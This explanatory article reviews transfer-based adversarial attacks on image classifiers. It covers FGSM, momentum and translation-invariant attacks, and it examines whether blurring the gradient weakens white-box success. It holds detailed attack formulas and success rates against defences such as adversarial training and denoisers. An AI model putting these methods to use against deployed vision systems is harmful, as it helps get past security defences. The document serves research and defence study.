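# Do adversarial attacks tuned to transfer stay strong in white-box settings and against normally trained models?

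## Which attacks, models and success rates are being compared?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Typically, the attacker changes every pixel of a photograph by a few shades, too little for most people to notice, and an image classifier then assigns the photograph to the wrong class. The attacker usually chooses the direction of each change by computing a gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each pixel changes. This requires the model's weights, which owners of deployed systems rarely share. But an image built to fool one model often fools others trained for the same task, a property called transferability. An attacker can therefore target a model without having its weights by building the image on another model whose gradients they can compute.

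The surrogate is the model the attacker can read, and the target is the model that receives the finished image. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer. Researchers have tuned many such attacks against defended targets. This tuning might weaken the attacks against the surrogate itself or against ordinary undefended models, and checking that requires success rates that are easy to confuse.

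### A bounded change that raises the loss

Write $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its correct label and $J(x,y)$ for the surrogate's loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The attacker looks for

$$x^{adv}=\arg\max_{x'} J(x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits $\|x'-x\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 is written 16/255. Transfer papers usually allow 16/255, while robustness benchmarks on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in most of this work, usually allow only 4/255. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept to 16/255 or less because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they perceive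 them at all.

The attacker raises the model's loss to get a wrong answer, but a higher loss doesn't always produce one. Kurakin and his co-authors therefore called every image the procedure produced "adversarial", whether or not it fooled the model. If only images that fooled the model counted as adversarial, every attack would have a 100% success rate.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such small changes could be enough. The model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, and the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the shift grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them.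 They hypothesised that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

### FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, takes the linear picture at its word and makes one step:

$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x J(x,y)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each gradient entry with $+1$ or $-1$ (or 0 where the entry is zero), so nearly every pixel changes by the full budget $\varepsilon$. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, it would rise by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, the largest increase possible within the budget.

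Real losses curve. The iterative version, I-FGSM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced as the "basic iterative method", takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0^{adv}=x,\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping function keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and within the range 0 to 255. With $T$ steps, a common choice is $\alpha=\varepsilon/T$, so a budget of $\varepsilon=16$ and ten steps give a step size of 1.6. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually means the same procedure started from a random point inside the budget.

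Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier steps. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and follows the sign of the total. With $d_t$ for the loss gradient at the current image $x_t^{adv}$, each step is

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

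The total starts at $g_0=0$. Gradient size varies a good deal from step to step, so MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its $\|\cdot\|_1$, the sum of its absolute entries, to put them all on one scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much earlier gradients count. With $\mu=0$ they don't count at all, and MI-FGSM reduces to I-FGSM. Transfer in the MI-FGSM tests was best at about $\mu=1$, where every earlier gradient counts in full.

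Their first experiment used Inception v3, an undefended image classifier, as the surrogate, with a budget of 16. FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and a related undefended model, Inception v4, on 28.2%. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 100% of images but Inception v4 on only 22.8%. MI-FGSM kept the 100% on the surrogate and reached 48.8% on Inception v4. Taking more steps therefore strengthened the attack on the surrogate but reduced transfer, and adding momentum raised transfer above FGSM's level without weakening the attack on the surrogate.

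### What the attacker knows and wants

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest that Google Brain ran for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, distinguishes three levels of access to the target model. In the white-box case, the attacker knows everything about the target, including its weights. In the black-box case with probing, the attacker can send the target inputs and observe its outputs, which is often enough to estimate gradients or train a copy. In the black-box case without probing, which includes transfer attacks, the attacker has to finish the image without querying the target.

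An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular label $y^{target}$. The targeted attack therefore lowers the loss for $y^{target}$ instead of raising the loss for the correct label. In I-FGSM, this means replacing $y$ with $y^{target}$ and putting a minus sign in front of $\alpha$.

Targeted attacks transfer far less well than untargeted ones. The best untargeted entry in the contest fooled the submitted defences on 78% of the image-and-defence pairs, while the best targeted entry produced its chosen label on 40%. Even the 40% probably overstates how well targeted attacks transfer. The winning team saw no transfer of its targeted examples and built them on several widely used models instead, so many of its successes may have come from defences that contained one of those models. The success rates that follow are for untargeted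 attacks unless labelled "targeted".

### Normally trained and defended targets

A normally trained model is trained on clean images and has no added defence. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) and *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) divide defended models into those trained with adversarial examples and those that process the input before classifying it.

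Adversarial training is the main method of the training kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from above, with $\delta$ for the perturbation. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to keep the average loss low even under the worst permitted $\delta$. In practice, a trainer approximates the inner step by running an attack on the current model, and the choice of attack matters a great deal. The paper's network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the paper's strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transferred examples.

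Training a model against single-step attacks can leave it more vulnerable to transferred examples than to white-box ones. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) examined an Inception v3 that earlier researchers had trained this way. It misclassified 26.6% of the single-step examples built on its own gradients and 36.3% of those built on an undefended Inception v4. For an ordinary Inception v3, the rates were 69.6% and 43.8%. The difference came from gradient masking. Adversarial training had made the loss curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient was no longer a useful guide for an attack, though other attacks still fooled the model easily.

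Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its training examples from other, fixed models, whose gradients the model in training cannot distort. This lowered the highest error rate over a set of transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but white-box attacks with several steps still broke the resulting models about as often as before. The early transfer papers use them as the standard defended targets, although these models are defended only in the sense that transferred examples fool them less often.

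The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is a network trained to estimate adversarial noise and subtract it from the input. An ordinary denoiser leaves a little noise behind, which the classifier's layers amplify until the answer changes. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) therefore trains the denoiser to make the classifier's outputs on the cleaned image match its outputs on the original, even if some pixels differ. HGD won the defence track of the NIPS contest with 95.3% average accuracy, although one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%.

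Purification is similar but uses a more general restoring network. NRP passes the image through a network trained to remove adversarial patterns, while DiffPure adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use. Randomised smoothing is often grouped with these methods, although it does not clean the image. It classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most frequent answer. In their contest report, Kurakin and colleagues warn that preprocessing and denoising defences have failed against attackers who know about them, and find them useful mainly when the attacker does not.

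### The simplest success rate

For a set $A$ of adversarial images and a target $f$, Wang and colleagues count the share that the target misclassifies:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in A}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv})\ne y_i\big),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of images and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f(x_i^{adv})=y_i^{target}$. If $f$ is the surrogate, the formula gives the white-box success rate. If $f$ is a different model that the attacker neither reads nor queries, it gives the transfer success rate, and it pays to keep transfer to normally trained models apart from transfer to defended ones.

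The benchmark runs the three attacks on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the iterative attacks take ten steps. The surrogate is ResNet-50, a normally trained convolutional network. The table lists some of the target models.

| Target | Role | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | surrogate | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | normally trained | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
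| Inception v3 | normally trained | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| ViT | normally trained | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Adversarially trained model | defended | 40.0% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| HGD | defended | 8.8% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| Randomised smoothing | defended | 26.8% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| NRP | defended | 53.1% | 42.3% | 58.5% |
| DiffPure | defended | 15.8% | 8.7% | 13.3% |

The 2017 pattern holds on newer targets. Over the benchmark's seven normally trained targets, the mean success rate is 19.6% for I-FGSM and 34.3% for MI-FGSM. An undefended model can also be harder to fool than a defended one. The transformer ViT, for example, has no defence but resists MI-FGSM better than four of the five defences do.

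In the row for the adversarially trained model, the success rate is oddly uniform, at about 40% for every attack. This is probably because the formula counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have given on the clean photograph. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that all their models classified correctly, and other definitions of success correct for it in other ways.

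### Ways of improving transfer

Momentum is one of several techniques that change the gradient steps. Another, variance tuning, corrects each gradient with the average gradient at nearby points. Input transformations keep the step rule but compute the gradient on an altered image. For instance, the diverse inputs method randomly resizes and pads the image, and Admix blends in a little of a picture from another class. The translation-invariant attack from *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) is also an input transformation, although in practice it blurs the gradient with a smoothing kernel, a small matrix of weights.

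Feature losses replace $J$ with a measure of the network's internal features, so that the attack disrupts features that several models are likely to rely on. Other techniques change the surrogate's forward or backward pass. Wang and colleagues also list attacks that train a separate network to generate the perturbation.

Ensemble attacks use several surrogate models at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the models' logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, and ran MI-FGSM on the average. Their examples fooled Inception v3 between 53.6% and 69.8% of the time when built on any one of three undefended models, and 87.9% of the time when built on all three. For an ensemble attack, white-box success refers to the models in the ensemble, and transfer can be measured only on a model left out of it.

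Many of these techniques are added to an existing attack, very often MI-FGSM, so each can be tested fairly against the same attack without it, called the baseline attack. If the surrogate, images, budget and number of steps stay the same, any difference in success comes from the technique.

The comparison then has to check separately whether adding the technique lowers the baseline attack's success rate on its own surrogate, and whether it lowers the rate on other normally trained models in exchange for gains against defended ones. Adding momentum to I-FGSM lowers neither rate. A technique tuned on defended targets could lower one but not the other, and a high success rate against defences would not show which.

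## Where does the claim that nothing is lost come from?

The claim comes from the 2019 paper in which Dong and colleagues introduced the translation-invariant attack. They designed the attack to fool defended models and tuned it on such models, and it nearly doubled MI-FGSM's average success rate against eight of them. They also wrote that the attack kept the baseline attacks' success rates in the white-box setting and against normally trained models. But the supporting tables, which are in an appendix, use a milder setting of the attack than the one that produced the gains against defended models.

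### Averaging over shifted images

The attack is motivated by a comparison of attention maps, which mark the regions of an image that contribute most to a model's prediction. Dong and colleagues drew these maps for three normally trained models and four defended ones. The normally trained models had similar maps, while the defended models relied on other regions. The researchers attribute this difference to the defences, which either train on different data or transform the image before classifying it. An adversarial image fitted closely to the regions the surrogate relies on should therefore transfer well to other normally trained models and badly to defended ones.

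Their remedy was to fit the image in many positions at once, so that it depends less on exactly where the surrogate is sensitive. Let $T_{ij}(x)$ be the image $x$ shifted by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other. The attacker looks for

$$x^{adv}=\arg\max_{x'}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,J(T_{ij}(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where $i$ and $j$ run from $-k$ to $k$ and the weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much each shift counts. With $k=0$ only the unshifted image is left, which is the ordinary attack.

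Computed directly, this is expensive. There are $(2k+1)^2$ shifted images, so $k=7$ means 225 gradients at every step instead of one.

### From 225 gradients to one

The gradient of a single term in the sum follows from the chain rule. The attacker computes the gradient at the shifted image and then shifts it back, so that each entry lines up with the pixel it came from:

$$\nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x),y)=T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla J\big|_{T_{ij}(x)}\Big).$$

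Next comes the assumption that saves the computation. Convolutional networks usually recognise an object wherever it sits in the frame, so Dong and colleagues assumed that a shift of a few pixels barely changes the gradient:

$$\nabla J\big|_{T_{ij}(x)}\approx\nabla J\big|_{x}.$$

Every term now uses the same gradient, and only the shifting back differs from term to term. The whole sum becomes

$$\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)=W*\nabla_x J(x,y),$$

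where $*$ is convolution and $W$ is a smoothing kernel of $(2k+1)\times(2k+1)$ weights, with $W_{i,j}=w_{-i,-j}$. Convolution replaces each gradient entry with a weighted average of the entries in the square around it. The attack therefore needs one gradient per step and a blur, which costs very little. Added to FGSM, it gives

$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(W*\nabla_x J(x,y)\big),$$

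called TI-FGSM. In the iterative attacks, the blur comes right after the gradient and before everything else in the step. TI-MI-FGSM adds it to MI-FGSM, and TI-DIM adds it to DIM, the diverse inputs method run with momentum. Neighbouring pixels share most of the entries in their averages, so they tend to get the same sign, and the finished perturbation has smooth patches where FGSM's looks like static.

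The assumption about the gradient is odd, though. The derivation produces a blur only because it moves the image and holds the gradient still. If shifting an image never changed the loss, the gradient would move with the image, and shifting it back would always return the original gradient. Averaging 225 identical copies of that gradient would produce no blur, apart from effects at the image's edges.

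Dong and colleagues tested the assumption by shifting 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and found that the average loss of four normally trained models varied smoothly. This doesn't settle the matter, because they measured losses and the derivation depends on gradients. Later evidence suggests that the gradients do change when the image is shifted. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, built perturbations on ResNet-50 with MI-FGSM and shifted each one across its own clean image by up to six pixels in each direction. The unshifted perturbations fooled ResNet-50 on 94.9% of images, but the average success rate over all the shifts was only 24%. If the gradient hardly depended on the image's position, shifting the perturbation should have reduced the success rate much less.

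The blur can still help transfer, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that the attack stays strong against the surrogate. The blurred gradient is no longer the surrogate's own gradient, and it is probably not a close estimate of the sum over shifts either, so white-box success has to be measured.

### Three kernels

Dong and colleagues wanted larger shifts to count for less, so that the perturbation would still work on the unshifted image. They compared three kernels, each scaled so that its weights add up to 1:

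- uniform: $W_{i,j}=1/(2k+1)^2$
- linear: $W_{i,j}\propto\big(1-\tfrac{|i|}{k+1}\big)\big(1-\tfrac{|j|}{k+1}\big)$
- Gaussian: $W_{i,j}\propto\exp\big(-\tfrac{i^2+j^2}{2\sigma^2}\big)$ with $\sigma=k/\sqrt{3}$

The smallest case, $k=1$, shows the difference. The uniform kernel gives all nine entries a weight of 1/9. The linear kernel gives 1/4 to the centre, 1/8 to each side and 1/16 to each corner. The Gaussian gives about 0.48, 0.11 and 0.02, so it blurs least. (Anyone repeating the work should know that the paper describes this Gaussian as having a radius of $3\sigma$, which would need $\sigma=k/3$. For a 15×15 kernel the two versions have a $\sigma$ of 4.0 and 2.3 pixels.)

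With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the uniform kernel was usually the worst against defended targets. TI-DIM fooled the denoiser HGD on 24.1% of images with the uniform kernel, 35.6% with the linear one and 38.3% with the Gaussian. The linear kernel was best for single-step TI-FGSM, but the Gaussian matched or beat it in most of the iterative tests, and the paper uses the Gaussian after that.

Dong and colleagues also varied the kernel size, trying every odd length from 1 to 21, again with Inception v3 as the surrogate. All five target models were defended. A 1×1 kernel leaves the baseline attack unchanged. Success rates rose as the kernel grew and levelled off after 15×15, so they used that size in the main experiments.

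### Gains against eight defences

The main experiments used the 1,000 images from the NIPS contest, a budget of 16/255, ten steps for the iterative attacks and a decay factor of 1. The surrogates were four normally trained models: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet v2-152. Each attack had the same settings with and without the blur.

Three of the eight defended targets came from ensemble adversarial training (Inc-v3-ens3, Inc-v3-ens4 and IncRes-v2-ens in the table). Another three were the best defences from the NIPS contest, including the second-placed R&P, which randomly resizes and pads the image. The last two process the image first, one by JPEG compression and the other by total variance minimisation, which smooths out small differences between neighbouring pixels.

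| Defended target | MI-FGSM, one surrogate (Inception v3) | TI-MI-FGSM, same surrogate | DIM, four surrogates | TI-DIM, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3-ens3 | 20.5% | 35.8% | 66.0% | 84.8% |
| Inc-v3-ens4 | 17.4% | 35.1% | 63.3% | 82.7% |
| IncRes-v2-ens | 9.5% | 25.8% | 45.9% | 78.0% |
| HGD | 6.9% | 25.7% | 57.7% | 82.6% |
| R&P | 8.7% | 23.9% | 51.7% | 81.4% |
| JPEG compression | 20.3% | 28.2% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
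| Total variance minimisation | 19.4% | 34.9% | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| Third-placed contest entry | 12.9% | 26.7% | 63.7% | 83.1% |

With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, the average over the eight targets rises from 14% to 30%. The largest increase is for HGD, from 6.9% to 25.7%. The gains hold for all four surrogates and all three baseline attacks, and most are between 5 and 30 percentage points.

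The paper's headline figure comes from the last column, where TI-DIM, built on all four surrogates at once, fooled the eight defences 82% of the time on average. DIM without the blur averaged 62%, so the blur adds about 20 points and the rest comes from input diversity, momentum and the ensemble. Against JPEG compression, the blur adds less than one point because DIM already succeeded on 82.5% of images.

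Other researchers have since obtained a similar result. In *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020) repeated the ensemble TI-DIM attack with ResNet v2-101 in place of ResNet v2-152. Its success rate averaged 82.0% over six of the same defences, compared with about 82% for those six in the original experiments. Its success rate was 49.9% against randomised smoothing, which the 2019 experiments did not include.

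The blur helped less when Dong and colleagues repeated the tests with a limit on the $L_2$ norm of the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares). This limit allows a large change to one pixel if others change less, and they set it so that the typical change was 10 out of 255. Ensemble TI-DIM then averaged 62% against the eight defences, and DIM 50%. When added to one-step FGSM built on the ensemble, the blur lowered success against four of the eight defences, the kind of target it was designed for, though by at most about a point.

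### The appendix tables

After presenting the single-surrogate gains, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that those comparisons cover only defended models. They then say that their attacks keep the baseline success rates in the white-box setting and against normally trained models, and refer the reader to the appendix. It gives these white-box rates:

| Surrogate and target | FGSM | TI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | TI-MI-FGSM | DIM | TI-DIM |
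|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 79.6% | 75.4% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Inception v4 | 72.6% | 68.1% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 64.3% | 63.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 81.3% | 78.9% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

The claim holds for the two iterative attacks. No success rate changes by more than half a percentage point, or five images in 1,000, and the change on Inception v3 from 97.8% to 97.9% is a single image. But these baselines fool the surrogate almost every time, so the attack could lose some strength without a visible drop in its success rate.

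FGSM has more room to fall, and it falls on all four surrogates, including by 4.2 points on Inception v3 and 4.5 on Inception v4. These losses are small next to the gains on defended targets, but they count against the claim that nothing is lost, because FGSM is one of the three baseline attacks the claim covers.

The transfer results use the same four surrogates, and the six normally trained targets are those four models plus VGG-16 and ResNet v1-152. Without the white-box cases, there are 60 comparisons between a baseline attack and its blurred version. The blurred version does better in 54, ties in one and does worse in five. All five drops are in the DIM table, with Inception v4 or ResNet v2-152 as the surrogate. Four are 2.4 points or less and could easily be noise. The largest is with ResNet v2-152 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target, where success drops from 77.8% to 73.9%.

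The count of 54 out of 60 overstates how much the blur usually helped on normally trained models, because two targets supply the large gains. Transfer to VGG-16 and ResNet v1-152 rose by 8 to 15 points in every comparison. Gains on the other four models were much smaller, usually a point or two for MI-FGSM. For DIM, the twelve changes on those four models averaged almost exactly zero.

Image size may explain the two exceptions. *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested another attack that produces patches of noise and found its largest gain, 17.2 points, on DenseNet-161. That model takes 224-pixel images, so adversarial images made at 299 pixels had to be shrunk, and the paper suggests that clustered noise survives shrinking better than scattered noise. VGG-16 and ResNet v1-152 normally take 224-pixel images too. If this is the reason, part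 of the gain on normally trained models comes from the size mismatch and would disappear with a surrogate that took 224-pixel images.

### Two kernel sizes

The appendix results on normally trained models, both white-box and transfer, all use a 7×7 kernel, while the single-surrogate and ensemble gains in the table of defences use a 15×15 kernel. The smaller kernel averages over 49 gradient entries and the larger over 225, so they are different attacks in practice, although both are called TI-FGSM, TI-MI-FGSM and TI-DIM.

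The change of kernel leaves the claim without the evidence it needs, because the paper reports neither a white-box rate nor a transfer rate on a normally trained target for the 15×15 kernel. The test of kernel sizes covered every odd length up to 21, but it included only defended targets. The paper does show that a 7×7 blur doesn't visibly weaken iterative attacks on normally trained models. However, that blur gives up some of the gain against defences, since success in the kernel-size test was still rising between 7×7 and 15×15. The 82% in the main text and the 97.9% in the appendix are results for two different attacks.

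Dong and colleagues state the smaller kernel size and justify it by saying that normally trained models rely on similar regions of the image. This fits their account of why transfer fails. If the surrogate and the target depend on the same regions, there is little mismatch for the blur to smooth over, so a small kernel should be enough.

This is a sensible reason for choosing 7×7, but it is weak support for the claim. It explains why normally trained targets don't need a large kernel, but not whether a large kernel weakens the attack against them. It probably does, since there would have been no need to change the kernel if 15×15 had done just as well, but that is a guess about results the paper doesn't contain. In the white-box setting, the surrogate and the target are the same model, so the mismatch is zero and the same reasoning would favour no blur at all.

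An attacker who cannot probe the target also may not know whether it is defended, but has to choose one kernel before sending the image. Picking the better kernel for each kind of target requires knowledge that the transfer setting is supposed to rule out.

### What later papers did with the kernel

Practices varied in later work. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) kept the split and widened it, setting the translation-invariant kernel to 5×5 for normally trained targets and 15×15 for targets from ensemble adversarial training.

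Gao and colleagues fixed the kernel at 15×15 but left the translation-invariant attacks out of their main comparison on normally trained models, on the grounds that these attacks are aimed more at defences. Their own attack has a kernel with a different job. It takes steps up to ten times the usual size, so many pixels overshoot the budget, and the kernel spreads the overshoot onto neighbouring pixels. For this kernel they did test normally trained targets, and the best size depended heavily on the target:

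- 3×3 for normally trained models
- 7×7 for models from ensemble adversarial training
- 21×21 for models with built-in feature denoising, when the surrogate was normally trained

Every increase in kernel size beyond 3×3 reduced transfer to normally trained models. This is not evidence about the translation-invariant kernel, because the two kernels act on different things. But both produce noise in patches, and the result is what we would expect if patches large enough to fool defences were too coarse for normally trained models.

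Zou and colleagues used a 15×15 kernel when they ran TI-DIM as a baseline and a 9×9 kernel in their own attack, which replaces the sign function and the momentum rule with gentler alternatives. They argue that a large blur discards gradient information, which does more harm to an attack that preserves more of it. This reason is unrelated to which regions a model relies on. Shrinking the kernel raised their attack's average success rate against six defences from 83.1% to 86.5%. So even against defended models, the best kernel size depends on the rest of the attack. Their transfer tables include only defended models, so they don't show how either size performs against normally trained ones.

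Liu and Wang come closest to running the missing test. They gave the translation-invariant attack a 15×15 kernel and ran it on nine normally trained models, using each in turn as the surrogate. On ResNet-50, its white-box success rate was 82.8%, compared with 94.9% for MI-FGSM. Transfer to the other normally trained models rose with some surrogates and fell with others.

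## Why might an attack that transfers better be weaker on the model it was built on?

Any technique that changes the direction of an attack should reduce its white-box strength, and Liu and Wang measured such a reduction. But the argument for this applies only to small steps, and the reduction may not show up in the success rate.

### The best small step

Write $g$ for the surrogate's gradient at the clean image and $\delta$ for the perturbation. If the perturbation is small enough, the loss changes almost linearly:

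$$J(x+\delta,y)-J(x,y)\approx\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The attacker can set each $\delta_i$ separately to any value from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Each term in the sum is at most $\varepsilon|g_i|$ and reaches that limit when $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. This is the FGSM step, and its gain, $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, is the largest possible.

Now suppose a transfer technique makes the attacker follow some other signs $s_i$. Wherever $s_i$ disagrees with the gradient, the pixel subtracts $\varepsilon|g_i|$ from the total instead of adding it, so each flipped sign costs twice its gradient entry:

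$$\text{gain}=\varepsilon\Big(\sum_i|g_i|-2\sum_{i:\,s_i\neq\mathrm{sign}(g_i)}|g_i|\Big).$$

The gain on the surrogate can therefore only stay the same or fall, whether the new signs come from a blur or from averaging gradients over altered images.

A perturbation with signs $s_i$ and size $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate raises the loss of a target with gradient $h$ by $\varepsilon\sum_i s_i h_i$. The signs that most increase the surrogate's loss need not maximize this sum. The technique improves transfer if its signs make the sum larger than the surrogate's own signs did.

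### An example with five pixels

In an invented example, the surrogate's gradient over a row of five pixels is $(3,-1,2,-4,1)$. Blurring it with the kernel $(1/4,1/2,1/4)$, with zeros beyond both ends of the row, gives $(1.25,\,0.75,\,-0.25,\,-1.25,\,-0.5)$. The second entry, for instance, is $3/4-1/2+2/4=0.75$. The signs change from $(+,-,+,-,+)$ to $(+,+,-,-,-)$.

| Model | Gradient | Gain with the original signs | Gain with the blurred signs |
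|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (3, −1, 2, −4, 1) | 11ε | 3ε |
| Normally trained target | (2, −1, 3, −2, 1) | 9ε | −1ε |
| Defended target | (2, 1, −1, −3, −1) | 2ε | 8ε |

On the surrogate, the blur flips three pixels whose gradient entries have sizes 1, 2 and 1. These sizes add up to 4, so the gain drops by 8ε.

The normally trained target has the same gradient signs as the surrogate, so the original step was already the best one for it too. After the blur, the step lowers this model's loss a little and makes the right answer more likely. The defended target has a smoother gradient, in which neighbouring pixels mostly share a sign, and the blurred signs match all five of its entries. The same blur can therefore strengthen the attack on a defended model while weakening it on the other two. With other gradients, it might strengthen the attack on every model except the surrogate.

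The sign function causes part of the damage. The third pixel's blurred gradient is only −0.25, but the attacker still moves that pixel by the full ε in the wrong direction.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what happens without the sign function, when the budget limits the $L_2$ norm of the perturbation. The best step then follows the gradient itself, and the target's loss rises by

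$$\varepsilon\,\|h\|_2\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The size of $h$ measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack, and $\cos\theta$, called gradient alignment, is the share of the white-box gain that survives the transfer. In the five-pixel example, following the blurred gradient raises the alignment with the defended target from 0.63 to 0.97. It lowers the alignment with the normally trained target from 0.91 to 0.34, and with the surrogate from 1 to 0.63. An attacker under this limit would keep 63% of the best gain on the surrogate, compared with 27% when using signs.

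They tested the measure on classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s and on detectors of Android malware. The better the two gradients aligned, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack on the same target. Most of these models were small, and the largest images had 784 pixels, so the result may not fully hold for ImageNet networks.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which studied larger models, also found that transfer depended strongly on the relationship between the two detectors. A shared network design mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study didn't measure gradients, so it supports the idea of alignment only indirectly.

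### Why the cost may not show

A success rate measures only whether the model's answer changed. Suppose, as a simplification, that an image's loss must rise by $m$ before the surrogate gets it wrong. In the example, the blur changes the outcome only for images with $m$ between 3ε and 11ε. If nearly every image needs less than 3ε, the success rate is saturated, and the two attacks will have almost identical rates even though the blurred one has lost nearly three quarters of its gain.

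Taking many steps makes saturation likely because, on a curved loss, recomputing the gradient lets an attack make up for a poor early step. On a strictly linear model, ten steps of ε/10 would end exactly where one step of ε does, and the blurred attack would still gain 3ε. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled its surrogate on about half the images and I-FGSM on almost all of them. This is probably why the 7×7 blur visibly weakened FGSM but not the iterative attacks in the appendix tables of Dong and colleagues.

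Curvature also means that an attack that transfers better may not be weaker on the surrogate. The argument applies to the best small step from the clean image, but a path made of such steps can climb to a low peak nearby and stop there. A path that ignores small bumps might reach a higher loss on both the surrogate and the target. Demontis and colleagues found something similar with poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model's training data instead of its input. In some cases, an attack optimised on a surrogate did more damage to the target than one optimised on the target itself. They attribute this to smoother surrogates, which can lead the attacker to better optima.

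The linear argument can fail even for a single step if the step is too large. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked an adversarially trained model with one step of 16/255, using the model's own gradient. Restricting the perturbation to smooth patterns raised the success rate, which could not have happened if the loss were linear. A possible reason is gradient masking, which Tramèr et al. had found in adversarially trained models.

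### Overfitting to the surrogate

The surrogate's best direction can be a poor one for the target, and the usual explanation is overfitting. An attacker can fit a perturbation so closely to one model that it fails on others, just as a model can fit its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Wang and colleagues describe I-FGSM as overfitting in this sense and say that momentum reduces it. On this view, white-box success is like a training score and transfer success is like a test score. Techniques that reduce overfitting usually lower the training score a little, so it would be unsurprising if an attack that transfers better were somewhat weaker on the surrogate.

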